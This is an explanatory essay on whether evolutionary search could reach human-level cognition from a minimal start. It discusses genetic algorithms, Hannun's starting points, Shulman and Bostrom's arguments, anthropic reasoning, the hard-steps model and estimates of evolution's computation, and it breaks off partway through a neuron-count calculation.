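# Whether evolutionary search from minimal starting structure can reach human-level cognition, and how long it would take

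## The question and how evolutionary search works

Evolutionary search is repeated copying with variation, in which the variants that do better leave more copies. The original case is natural selection, which over some four billion years turned very simple living things into humans and many other species. Computer scientists have used the same kind of process in software since the 1960s to design circuit layouts, work schedules, game strategies and the connections of neural networks. It is an open question whether such a process could reach human-level cognition from a minimal starting structure, and how long it would take.

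Human-level cognition means matching human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Excelling at a single task is not enough, since software has long been better than people at many single tasks. A starting structure is minimal if it contains little or none of the organisation the search must find.

The answer depends heavily on what the search starts with. It could begin with random symbols that cannot copy themselves, programs that already copy themselves, or a neural network whose layout an engineer has chosen, and these leave very different amounts of work for the search to do. Supplying more structure saves computing time, but the engineer then does part of the design work that natural evolution did without a designer, and may accidentally rule out good solutions.

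### One generation, step by step

The best-known form of evolutionary search is the genetic algorithm, which John Holland of the University of Michigan first described in the 1960s. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) illustrates it with a robot that has to get from an entrance to an exit. Two bits stand for each move: 00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward and 11 for right. A simplified version with four moves needs 8 bits. Suppose the robot moves one square at a time on a grid, without turning, and the exit is two squares forward and two to the right.

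The 8-bit string is the genotype, the inherited description that varies. The four moves are the phenotype, which the description produces. The table of two-bit codes is the encoding, the rule that turns the genotype into the phenotype. This encoding is direct because each move has its own bits. An indirect encoding would generate several moves from a shared rule, such as "repeat the last two moves".

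A fitness function decides which variants leave more copies. Here it can be 8 minus the number of squares between the robot's final position and the exit, so that a robot at the exit scores 8. Each test of one string is an evaluation. Four random strings might give this first generation:

| Genotype | Phenotype | Squares from exit | Fitness | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
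| 10 01 10 00 | forward, left, forward, backward | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10 11 10 01 | forward, right, forward, left | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 00 01 11 00 | backward, left, right, backward | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 11 00 01 10 | right, backward, left, forward | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 1 |

The program then selects strings by making four random draws, in which each string's chance equals its share of the total fitness of 16. The string with fitness 6 has a 6/16 chance in each draw, so it can expect 1.5 copies on average. The actual number of copies varies around this average. In TJHSST's *A Genetic Algorithm By Hand*, a classroom exercise with the same arithmetic, a string with 1.97 expected copies gets two and a string with 0.22 gets none.

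Mutation then flips a few bits at random. Suppose it changes the seventh bit in one copy of the best string, which becomes 10 11 10 11, or forward, right, forward, right. That robot reaches the exit and scores 8. Suppose it also changes the first bit of the last string, whose robot now goes left instead of right and drops from 4 to 2. The new generation has scores of 8, 6, 4 and 2, and its average has risen from 4 to 5 even though one of the two mutations was harmful. Two mutations in one generation is unusually many for strings this short. At Mitchell's example rate of 0.001 per bit, these 32 bits would change about once in 31 generations. Most genetic algorithms also use crossover, in which two parents exchange the ends of their strings. The program then repeats the cycle, typically for 50 to 500 generations or more.

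The fitness landscape is the map from every possible genotype to its fitness, with neighbours one mutation apart. There are 256 possible 8-bit strings, each with eight neighbours, and six of the 256 reach the exit. Some strings that miss the exit can't be improved by a single mutation. For example, the moves right, right, forward, left score 6. Changing "left" to "forward" would solve the problem, but the codes for those two moves (01 and 10) differ in both bits, and none of the string's eight neighbours scores higher than 6. The population therefore has to go through a change that brings no gain before it can improve.

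If the designer had swapped the codes for "forward" and "right", a single flip would have been enough. This is an example of representational bias, the tendency of an encoding and its mutations to make some designs easy to reach and others hard. The bias hardly matters with 256 strings, since a computer can try them all. Mitchell's version of the problem has 100 moves, which gives 2^200 strings, or about 10^60. That is too many to try, so the search depends on where the good strings lie relative to one another. In natural evolution, unlike in the robot example, the criteria of fitness also keep changing as the creatures evolve, as Mitchell points out.

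### Hannun's four starting points

In the robot example, a designer wrote the copying procedure, the mutation rule, the encoding and the fitness function, and supplied a robot that could already move. In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, the machine-learning researcher Awni Hannun (2021) ranks possible starting points by how much the designer supplies.

Emergent evolution needs the least starting structure, because the designer specifies only a set of possible states and a rule that leads from each state to the next. The system might be a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule) or an artificial chemistry (simulated molecules that react with one another). Nothing copies itself at first, so self-replication, mutation and competition all have to arise from the rule. The designer also needs a way to notice when they do, because a few replicators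 are easy to miss in a huge simulation.

In a meta-evolutionary algorithm, the first individuals can already replicate, and the designer provides an initial encoding, fitness function and method of reproduction. At least one of those components can then evolve along with the individuals, and in the complete form all of them can.

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm, like the one that steered the robot, keeps these components fixed and changes only the genotype. Ordinary machine learning, at the far end, has no generations. The designer picks one network architecture, a learning objective and an optimisation method, and the computer adjusts the numbers inside that network to fit data.

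Hannun treats the choice among these as a trade-off. He defines an assumption as any modelling choice that narrows the set of states the simulation could otherwise have reached, and he measures its size by the amount of narrowing. Let A(S) be the total size of the assumptions at starting point S, and T(S) the computing time that the search then needs to develop machine intelligence. The best starting point is the one that makes the sum smallest:

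S* = arg min over S of [ A(S) + T(S) ]

Both terms need suitable scaling. Fewer assumptions leave more room for intelligence to appear, but they also give the computer a larger space to explore, and it spends much of its time on uninteresting behaviour. Hannun suggests that almost any system able to carry out arbitrary computations might be enough for intelligence to emerge eventually, though such systems may differ greatly in how much computation they would need.

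The formula is useful for stating the problem, but it can't be used to calculate a number. Hannun gives no scale for comparing a narrowing of possibilities with hours of computing, and he leaves T(S) mostly unspecified. Another weakness is that A(S) measures the size of an assumption, while the length of a search depends mostly on whether the assumption is correct. In the robot example, a designer who bans "left" and "backward" cuts the 256 strings to 16 and keeps all six solutions. Banning "right" and "forward" also leaves 16 strings, but none of them is a solution.

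To estimate the time roughly, Hannun uses natural history, replacing A(S) with C(S), the complexity of the most advanced organism alive at a given date. Starting with a more complex organism makes the program harder to write but shortens the wait until something like a human appears. On his timeline, complexity turns upward about 3.5 billion years after the Earth formed, with the first large multicellular organisms. A simulation that started from a digital equivalent of that point would skip most of the wait without requiring anyone to design a complex animal. Organisms of that time already had DNA, mutation and machinery for reading genes, and these were still evolving, which is why Hannun favours meta-evolutionary algorithms. The evidence is thin because the complexity curve rests on his own judgement and, as he acknowledges, natural history is a sample of one.

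### Three measures of time

"How long" can mean generations, evaluations or computing operations. A generation is one cycle of testing, selection and mutation. Researchers in evolutionary computing usually measure effort in evaluations, or tests of candidates, because testing typically takes more computation than any other step. A FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second.

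If every candidate gets one test, the number of evaluations is the population size times the number of generations. Mitchell describes an experiment in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod evolved strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate. He encoded each strategy in 70 bits, which allows about 10^21 strategies, and used a population of twenty. Fifty generations would take 1,000 evaluations, enough to test only a tiny fraction of the possible strategies.

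Each measure converts to calendar time in its own way:

- For generations, multiply their number by the duration of one. They have to run one after another, because each depends on the results of the last.
- For evaluations, multiply their number by the time that one takes, and divide by the number that the machine can run at once.
- For FLOP, divide the total by the FLOP/s that the machine can sustain.

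At a minute per evaluation, the 1,000 evaluations take about 17 hours on one processor and 50 minutes on twenty. More processors help only if a single evaluation can be split among them. If testing a candidate for human-level cognition required a twenty-year upbringing, fifty generations would take a thousand years on any number of machines, unless the simulation ran faster than real time.

Converting FLOP to time is simpler. A search that requires 10^25 FLOP would take about 32 years on Japan's K computer, which ran at 10^16 FLOP/s and was the fastest supercomputer when Shulman and Bostrom wrote about it in 2012. A machine a hundred times faster would take less than four months.

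*Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) puts a generation at minutes for bacteria and about 20 years for humans. Four billion years of natural history would hold 200 million generations of 20 years, or about 10^14 generations of 20 minutes. The number of generations is therefore a poor measure of effort unless it is given with the population size and the resources each life requires.

### Two opposed arguments

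The idea that engineers could outpace natural selection predates the genetic algorithm. Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty people might write a program for an adult mind by hand in fifty years. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to try one after another and see which learned better. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

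Turing wrote that "the survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages," and he expected an intelligent experimenter to speed it up. The experimenter also need not rely on random mutation, and one who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Turing left open how much to build into the child machine, which might be as simple as possible or might contain a complete system of logical inference. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

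The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, drew a stronger conclusion from evolution's success. He argued that if a thing has evolved naturally, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and engineers then surpassed biological flight within a few decades. The philosopher David Chalmers later argued more compactly that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people probably can too, before long.

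Neither version says that engineers would have to use evolution to do it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, therefore separate two arguments. Their argument from problem difficulty infers only that intelligence cannot be extremely hard to engineer by some method or other. Their argument from evolutionary algorithms is the one that bears on evolutionary search, and it runs as follows:

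1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If human intelligence evolved, then reaching it is "non-hard" for a process of evolution.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms to recreate, on a human timescale, the cumulative optimisation that natural selection carried out in our evolutionary past, for any evolutionary process that was non-hard.
4. Therefore, before long, people who run genetic algorithms will be able to produce some results comparable to those of evolution, including human-level intelligence.

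Calling intelligence "non-hard" means that evolving it doesn't take extraordinary luck: a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce intelligence at that level. The first premise isn't enough to support the second, because observers would find that evolution had produced them however rare that outcome was. The third premise concerns the amount of computation required, and Shulman and Bostrom did not think that faster hardware alone would make it true, even with another century of growth in computing power. It depends on how much less computation a well-designed search needs than natural evolution did.

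The recapitulation argument is that it cannot be cheap enough if it starts from almost nothing. Set out in the same manner:

1. Human cognition rests on a long series of earlier products of evolution, among them reliable copying, a usable encoding, bodies that develop, nervous systems and learning.
2. A search that starts without these has to find them, and will do so only where its candidates face problems like those that living things faced.
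3. Natural evolution took billions of years and enormous populations to solve those problems, and a blind search in software has no general way round them.
4. Therefore, a search from a minimal start has to repeat long stretches of natural history before it reaches human-level cognition.

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states a form of the second premise, that artificial agents need to face the problems life faces in nature to converge on the cognitive abilities found there. It also concedes that a simulation cannot feasibly match the freedom of the natural environment or the adaptability that DNA gives organisms. Center on Long-Term Risk's post *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* argues against such appeals to evolution. It attributes a more sweeping version to a sceptic who says that evolution took billions of generations of billions of individuals to make a bird,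 so perhaps engineers will also have to evolve flying machines through generations of crashes.

Aeroplanes are a good answer to that sceptic, but a weaker one to the recapitulation argument, because engineers designed the aeroplane rather than evolving it. Hannun observes that flight evolved independently four times but was easier to design from the principles of aeronautics, while the wheel is simple to design but is thought to have evolved only once, in the bacterial flagellum. Human-like intelligence differs from both because it is hard to design and rare in nature. The history of flight therefore supports Moravec's confidence in engineering, but it does not show that an artificial evolutionary search would be quick.

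*Born to Learn* (2017), a review of evolved neural networks that can learn, reports that intelligent software did not emerge from evolution as easily as the field's pioneers had hoped. The review gives the simplicity of the early algorithms and the high demand for computing as likely reasons. Better algorithms and faster machines could remove both obstacles, so the slow start is weak evidence for recapitulation. However, the review adds that biologists do not know which stepping stones were the hardest for natural evolution, so it is difficult to tell which ones an engineer most needs to supply.

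Shulman and Bostrom reply that a computer search need not repeat all of evolution, because most of what evolution did had little to do with intelligence. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that power a cell. Evolution also drove contests between parasites and immune systems, kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and got stuck where a human observer would have changed course. They think an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning could plausibly work better than a copy of nature. A sceptic may insist that the search needs a realistic physical world, which evolution already had but a computer would need a great deal of computation to simulate.

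Much of this disagreement is about which parts of natural history were necessary steps towards cognition and which were accidents of life on Earth. In Hannun's terms, the proposed shortcuts of supplying energy, choosing an environment and writing a fitness function that rewards reasoning all reduce T(S) by increasing A(S). If a search with these built in reached human-level cognition, it would confirm the argument from evolutionary algorithms, but it would not show whether emergent evolution, which starts with no replicators and no fitness function, could do the same in a feasible time.

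## What the history of life can and cannot show

As far as anyone knows, only one evolutionary search has reached human-level cognition, and it took about four billion years. The length of each stage in that history can be a misleading measure of its difficulty, because a stage may be long or short for other reasons. Even if complex cells took more than a billion years to appear and human reasoning took a few million, complex cells were not necessarily the harder step, and they might not be in an artificial search.

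### From the first cells to humans

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compiles most of the dates below. The oxygen dates come from *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024), and the dates at which animal lineages split come from Shulman and Bostrom.

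| Event | Years ago |
|---|---|
| Oceans form | 4.4 to 4.2 billion |
| Earliest evidence of life | 4.1 to 3.5 billion |
| Oxygen becomes a lasting part of the air | 2.4 to 2.2 billion |
| Earliest evidence of eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 1.9 to 1.6 billion |
| Firm evidence of sexual reproduction | 1.2 billion |
| Last common ancestor of humans and octopuses | at least 560 million |
| Oxygen settles near its modern level | 420 to 400 million |
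| Vertebrates live on land | 340 million |
| Last common ancestor of humans and crows | about 300 million |
| Last common ancestor of humans and elephants | about 100 million |
| Last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees | about 6 million |
| *Homo sapiens* | at least 200,000 |
| Oldest artwork | about 80,000 |

The scientists who helped with the timeline in Quanta Magazine's *Life's Big Leaps* all stressed that dates this old are approximate and much debated. For example, carbon isotopes suggest that life existed 4.1 billion years ago, while microfossils and layered microbial mats support a date of 3.5 billion years ago. The 600-million-year difference is about as long as animals with brains have existed.

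If life began 3.8 billion years ago, roughly 85 percent of its history had passed before the common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived. That ancestor was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated within the last 0.2 percent of life's history.

### Where the time went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that perception and movement took most of evolutionary history to develop, and that reasoning came quickly afterwards. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can sense its surroundings and act in them, and that artificial intelligence researchers should therefore start with insect-like robots and add abilities in layers. Each layer in his robots was a simple controller that responded to a few sensor readings. One controller made the robot wander, for example, and another stopped it short of obstacles.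 Fixed wiring determined which controller took priority.

The dates only partly support Brooks. Animals had been evolving ways to sense and move for more than 550 million years before the last six million years of human evolution. But single-celled life had evolved for much longer before that. Brooks could count that period too, since bacteria sense and respond to their surroundings, but it also includes the origin of the genetic code, photosynthesis and the eukaryotic cell.

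The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, agreed that much behaviour needs no reasoning. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle can see whether a piece fits, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so they don't need to plan ahead. According to Kirsh, Brooks thought about 97 percent of human activity was like this and needed no concepts. For Kirsh, a concept lets a creature pick out a property that several things share and combine it freely with other properties. A person with the concept "red" can consider whether an apple or a tin of paint might be red, even when neither is in view.

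Kirsh listed activities for which local cues are not enough to determine what to do, including predicting what other agents will do, preparing for dangers out of sight and following advice from someone with a different viewpoint. Even making tea for guests involves counting them and checking that there are enough cups. Brooks's controllers might pour and stir, but the host has to organise the whole task. Kirsh was not convinced that work on robots that wandered and followed corridors would lead to such abilities.

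His objection also weakens the argument from dates. If concepts are a different kind of ability, and not another layer of control, elapsed time alone can't show whether they arrived quickly because they were easy to add or because an unlikely change happened to come early on this planet.

Hannun puts the turning point much earlier, at the first large multicellular organisms about a billion years ago. Multicellularity itself was probably not the obstacle, since it seems to have originated independently more than 40 times, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note. The eukaryotic cell is a more likely obstacle, because it appears to have evolved only once and took over a billion years to emerge from simpler cells. A simulation that starts with multicellular organisms, as Hannun suggests, would have an equivalent of that cell built in. This would supply the most valuable part of the search if the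 eukaryotic cell arose through extraordinary luck, but if only a lack of oxygen held it back, the simulation would just skip a delay that software would never have faced.

### The observation selection effect

Brooks and Hannun both treat Earth's history as typical, but observers can only find themselves on worlds that produced observers. The resulting distortion of evidence is called an observation selection effect. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with biological sonar. If sonar hardly ever evolved, a civilisation would probably find none on its own planet, so the sonar of bats and dolphins is evidence that sonar is not extremely hard to evolve. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its planet.

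Shulman and Bostrom compare two extreme cases. In one, most planets with life produce human-level intelligence, and in the other only one in 10^1000 does. In both cases, the inhabitants of every planet where such intelligence evolved would look back on an unbroken line of ancestors. But in the second case, even a perfect simulation of one planet would almost certainly fail to produce human-level intelligence, so a programmer would need enough computing power to simulate a vast number of planets.

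Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading approaches with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them knows the set-up and learns that her room is among the first ten. How should she think the coin landed?

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she reasons as if she were a random draw from all the observers in her reference class, the group she counts herself as part of. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 percent of people would be there if it landed tails. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101.

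Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things equal. Before she learns her room number, she considers tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning her room number cancels that advantage, so heads and tails become equally likely.

If the reference class is evolved civilisations, then under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) the fact that humans evolved is not evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, because every civilisation observes that it evolved in either case. Facts about abilities that observers don't need, such as echolocation, are still informative. Someone who thinks echolocation is equally likely to exist on 1 percent or on 100 percent of comparable planets should, after finding it on Earth, consider the second possibility 100 times as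 likely as the first.

Someone who accepts SIA gets a very different answer. If intelligence evolves easily, there would be 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as there would be if it were hard to evolve, so a person who began undecided would come to think the easy case 10^1000 times as likely. Even evidence that favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one would make almost no difference. Shulman and Bostrom add that humans' late arrival and the absence of visible aliens complicate the result, and might favour an intermediate difficulty, with intelligence usually taking several billion years to evolve.

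Under SIA, anyone who gives any nonzero initial probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must end up certain of it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues object that SIA would also support any bizarre theory that posits enough copies of Earth. SIA settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence, which makes it a weak basis for forecasting an engineering project. Without it, the argument has to rest on the details of Earth's history.

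### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of the same ability in separate lineages, is useful evidence here because the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in the observers' own ancestry. Shulman and Bostrom describe impressive abilities in octopuses, crows and elephants, which are outside that ancestry. Octopuses remember, signal visually and use tools, and they have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. A crow named Betty, with no prior training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and can pass the mirror test, in which an animal recognises its own reflection.

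These cases are strong evidence against the idea that learning, memory and tool use were extremely unlikely to evolve from the first simple nervous systems. They are weaker evidence about what happened earlier. All these animals inherited a nervous system from the same ancestor, and according to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once. That ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made large, capable brains possible later. Similarly, eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share regulatory genes such as PAX6, which their common ancestor already had.

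The last step, from the cognition of a crow or elephant to that of a human, is also uncertain, because no other lineage is known to have completed it. The step may be very hard, or the first species to complete it may take over the niche, as humans may have done when other hominins died out. Animal brains may also work in ways that can't be scaled up. A chess program beats every human at chess, but its methods don't carry over to other tasks, and an octopus brain could likewise work in a way that doesn't extend to human-level cognition.

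A search that starts with artificial neurons and a learning rule begins at roughly the stage of evolution where the evidence from convergent evolution begins. A search from a minimal starting structure must also get through the earlier stages, for which we have no such evidence.

### The hard-steps model

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter proposed another way to learn from a single history. He noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. Biology determines how long intelligence takes to evolve, and nuclear physics determines how long a star lasts, so he saw no reason for the two times to be similar. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than stars age, observers should find themselves on younger planets. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than a star lasts. If he is right, most planets never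 produce observers, and the few that do tend to produce them late.

He traced the long wait to a few hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time is longer than the time a planet stays habitable. Suppose that observers need n such steps, in order, within a habitable window of length T. Once a step becomes possible, it has a constant chance λ of happening per unit of time. The expected wait is 1/λ, and for a very hard step λT is far below 1. The dates then follow a simple pattern:

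1. The probability density for the steps to happen at dates x1 < x2 < ... < xn is λ1·e^(−λ1·x1) × λ2·e^(−λ2·(x2−x1)) × ..., with one factor for each step.
2. Since every λT is small, the exponentials are all close to 1. The density is then about λ1·λ2·...·λn, whatever the dates.
3. Adding this up over all ordered sets of dates inside the window gives the chance that a planet finishes in time, about λ1·λ2·...·λn × T^n / n!.
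4. Dividing the density by this chance leaves only the planets that finish. The λs cancel, and the density becomes n!/T^n, so every ordered set of dates is equally likely. The steps fall like n darts that land at random along a line of length T.
5. The darts cut the line into n + 1 pieces that add up to T. No piece tends to be longer than another, so each has an expected length of T/(n + 1).

The last piece is the habitable time left after the final step. The average length of each piece does not depend on the rates of the steps, so on a planet where every step is completed in time, a step with an expected wait of ten billion trillion years takes no longer, on average, than one with an expected wait of a hundred billion years.

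*Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) used this result to argue that the early appearance of life on Earth does not show that life starts easily. Shulman and Bostrom quote its illustration, in which a person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about successes. Without the time limit, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In one successful hour, the times might be 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easiest locks still take noticeably less time than the others, but the three harder ones take similar times despite their very different averages.

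### Earth's figures

Suppose the window opened when the oceans formed 4.2 billion years ago and will close a billion years from now, when a brighter Sun makes Earth too hot for complex life. Its length, T, is then 5.2 billion years. Setting the remaining billion years equal to T/(n + 1) gives n = 5.2/1.0 − 1, or about four hard steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the remaining time at 0.8 to 1.3 billion years, which gives three to five steps.

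Watson's (2008) best guess was also four steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter raised his estimate to five or six. He had originally proposed only one or two because he assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily.

These estimates are less precise than they look. In the model, a planet that completes all n steps within a window of length T has a (t/T)^n chance of completing them by time t. With a single hard step, 19 percent of successful planets would produce observers at least as late in the window as Earth did. With twelve steps, 8 percent would produce them at least as early as Earth did. Neither percentage is low enough to rule out that number of steps. Hanson found that with seven steps and 1.1 billion years left, 21 percent of successful planets would be as early as Earth.

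The spacing of known transitions offers another check on the hard-steps model. Mills and colleagues collected the most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.87 billion that T/(n + 1) gives for five steps. However, the model makes the gaps equal only on average. Individual gaps should vary by roughly 0.7 billion years, but those between the candidates vary by only 0.2 to 0.4 billion. The gaps are more even than the model would usually produce, perhaps because researchers already knew the dates when they proposed the candidates.

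The model is more useful for ruling out possibilities. A long series of lucky breaks should have pushed the arrival of humans closer to the end of the window, so Shulman and Bostrom conclude that luck could not have helped evolution at hundreds or thousands of points. Several hard steps are also unlikely to have occurred in recent history. If humans were the last of five, the other four would fall at random over the preceding 4.2 billion years, and the chance that any of them came within the last six million is about 0.6 percent. Shulman adds that the early steps may matter little to an engineer, who already has computers and doesn't need to invent multicellular life.

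All this assumes that steps are permanent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extended the model to catastrophes that undo earlier transitions. Planets where intelligence evolves despite such setbacks will tend to be those where the vulnerable steps followed one another quickly, so the simple formula may count too few hard steps. Dead ends could also make intelligence rare without affecting the timing of the steps, for example if an inferior kind of nervous system usually evolved first and kept out better ones.

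### How rare could the steps be?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated the rates of a fixed set of evolutionary steps from the dates of the origin of life, eukaryotes, sex and human intelligence. They corrected for the fact that observers exist only on planets where all the steps happen in time. Most earlier researchers had assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were.

Under this model, the fossil record can rule out fast rates but sets no limit on slow ones. A transition that took a billion years is very unlikely to have had an expected wait of only 100 million. But expected waits of a trillion years and a million trillion years fit the dates almost equally well, because the likelihood levels off at a positive value as the expected wait grows.

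Bayesian estimates also need a prior, the probabilities assigned before looking at the data. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treated every order of magnitude of the expected wait for a transition as equally likely, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10^10 billion years. With four transitions, this prior gave an 18 percent probability to rates at which intelligence had more than a 1 percent chance of evolving within Earth's lifetime. Taking the dates of the transitions into account lowered that probability to 0.03 percent.

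Much of this pessimism comes from the upper end of the prior. The four-step model puts even 10 percent of the weight on rates with better than a 10 percent chance of success only if each expected wait is capped at about 16 billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a cap unreasonably strict. They argue that a transition might need a particular combination of N independent elements, which would make its rate fall as 2^−N. But such counts can mislead, as their own example shows. A protein of 300 units has more than 10^285 possible shapes, yet most proteins fold within seconds because their energy landscape guides them. Evolution shaped proteins to fold that way, however, and nothing comparable may have guided the chemistry before life. Nobody knows whether the major transitions were more like guided folding or an unguided search through combinations.

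A second, independent instance of a transition would be better evidence, because it would rule out extremely long waits for that transition. Adopting the self-indication assumption (SIA) would also overturn the result, because SIA gives more weight to rates that produce more observers.

### The case against hard steps

In a February 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They offer another explanation for the model's two main pieces of evidence, that the crucial transitions seem to have happened only once and that humans arrived so late, but they do not claim to have refuted the model.

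A transition may look unique because the other instances left no trace. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently acquired a similar photosynthetic structure, only 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not know that the transition had happened twice.

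The first occurrence of a transition may also prevent a second. Early oxygen-producing bacteria could have outcompeted any rivals before those rivals had perfected the chemistry, and the oxygen the bacteria released destroyed the conditions in which life began. Either transition could therefore have happened only once without being improbable.

Mills and colleagues argue that environmental conditions delayed the arrival of humans. Eukaryotes probably needed some oxygen, which the air did not hold until 52 percent of Earth's history had passed. Humans need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level, which the air reached reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91 percent of Earth's history had passed. Carter could see no reason why intelligence should have been delayed, but slow oxygenation would be one.

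Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2021. They changed their model so that vertebrates could not live on land until oxygen rose, and intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates lived on land. Fast rates became more likely, but more than 60 percent of the probability stayed on rates with less than a one in 10^12 chance of producing intelligence. They dated the rise in oxygen to 800 million years ago, 460 million years before land vertebrates. Mills and colleagues prefer a later date, which shortens that gap to between 60 and 80 million years and would favour fast rates more strongly. The remaining probability on very slow rates again depends heavily on the prior.

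The oxygen explanation also has gaps. The earliest evidence of eukaryotes dates from 300 to 800 million years after oxygen became a lasting part of the air. There may have been enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before they appeared, although researchers disagree about both how much oxygen there was and how much early animals needed. Oxygen can't explain when life or photosynthesis began, and Mills and colleagues suggest other conditions for those, such as cooling seas. They also concede that the rise of oxygen might have been improbable, in which case the hard steps would have been geological. Their alternative is plausible for the later transitions, but it doesn't yet show that any of them was easy.

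### What one history implies about timescale

Depending on which side of the dispute is right, four billion years could be too low or too high an estimate of how long the search takes. If there were hard steps, four billion years is how long the search took on an exceptionally lucky planet, and a typical search under the same conditions could take vastly longer. If life was mostly waiting for oxygen, the search itself took much less than four billion years, and software could skip the wait. The figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for an artificial search, even before accounting for differences in population size and speed.

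The evolution of octopuses and crows from animals with simple nervous systems is a better guide to what evolutionary search can do than the transitions before and after it. It took roughly half a billion years and happened more than once, so a single lucky run is an unlikely explanation. This is some evidence that a search starting with neurons and a body could reach the abilities of a clever animal. A search that starts from nothing must first reproduce more than three billion years of earlier evolution, in which the decisive transitions may each have happened only once. A search for human-level cognition must also make a final transition that may have happened only once.

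Astronomers may eventually learn how life developed on other planets. If oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on Earth-like planets with life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis was probably not a hard step. If these planets almost never have such atmospheres, the hard step could be photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen in the air. Neither finding would show how often animals go on to evolve human-level cognition.

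## Estimates of the computation that natural evolution used

Natural evolution tested vast numbers of organisms at once, so the computation needed to repeat it depends on how much took place each year as well as on the number of years. Several researchers have estimated the total, with results ranging from about 10^37 to 10^60 operations. The estimates differ largely because some are based on the activity of neurons and others on the copying of DNA, the behaviour of atoms or the energy in sunlight.

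Some published comparisons mix up total computation, measured in FLOP, with the rate of computation, measured in FLOP/s. A machine would have to sustain about 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s to perform 10^41 FLOP in one year (about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds).

### Shulman and Bostrom's count of neurons

The world holds 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus) but only about 10^19 insects. Shulman and Bostrom nevertheless based their estimate on animals with brains. Testing is the main cost of an artificial search, and a test of cognition plausibly means simulating a brain while it develops, learns and acts. Their calculation goes as follows:

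1. Give each of the 10^19 insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5. That makes 10^24 neurons, which is on the high side because most small insects may have only a few thousand.
2. Multiply by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Humans hardly affect the sum. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each, or less than 10^18 neurons in all.
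3. Choose a cost per neuron. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP for each simulated second, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments cost 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. Models that treat whole groups of neurons as a unit cost 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one. The full range is therefore about 1 to 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron.
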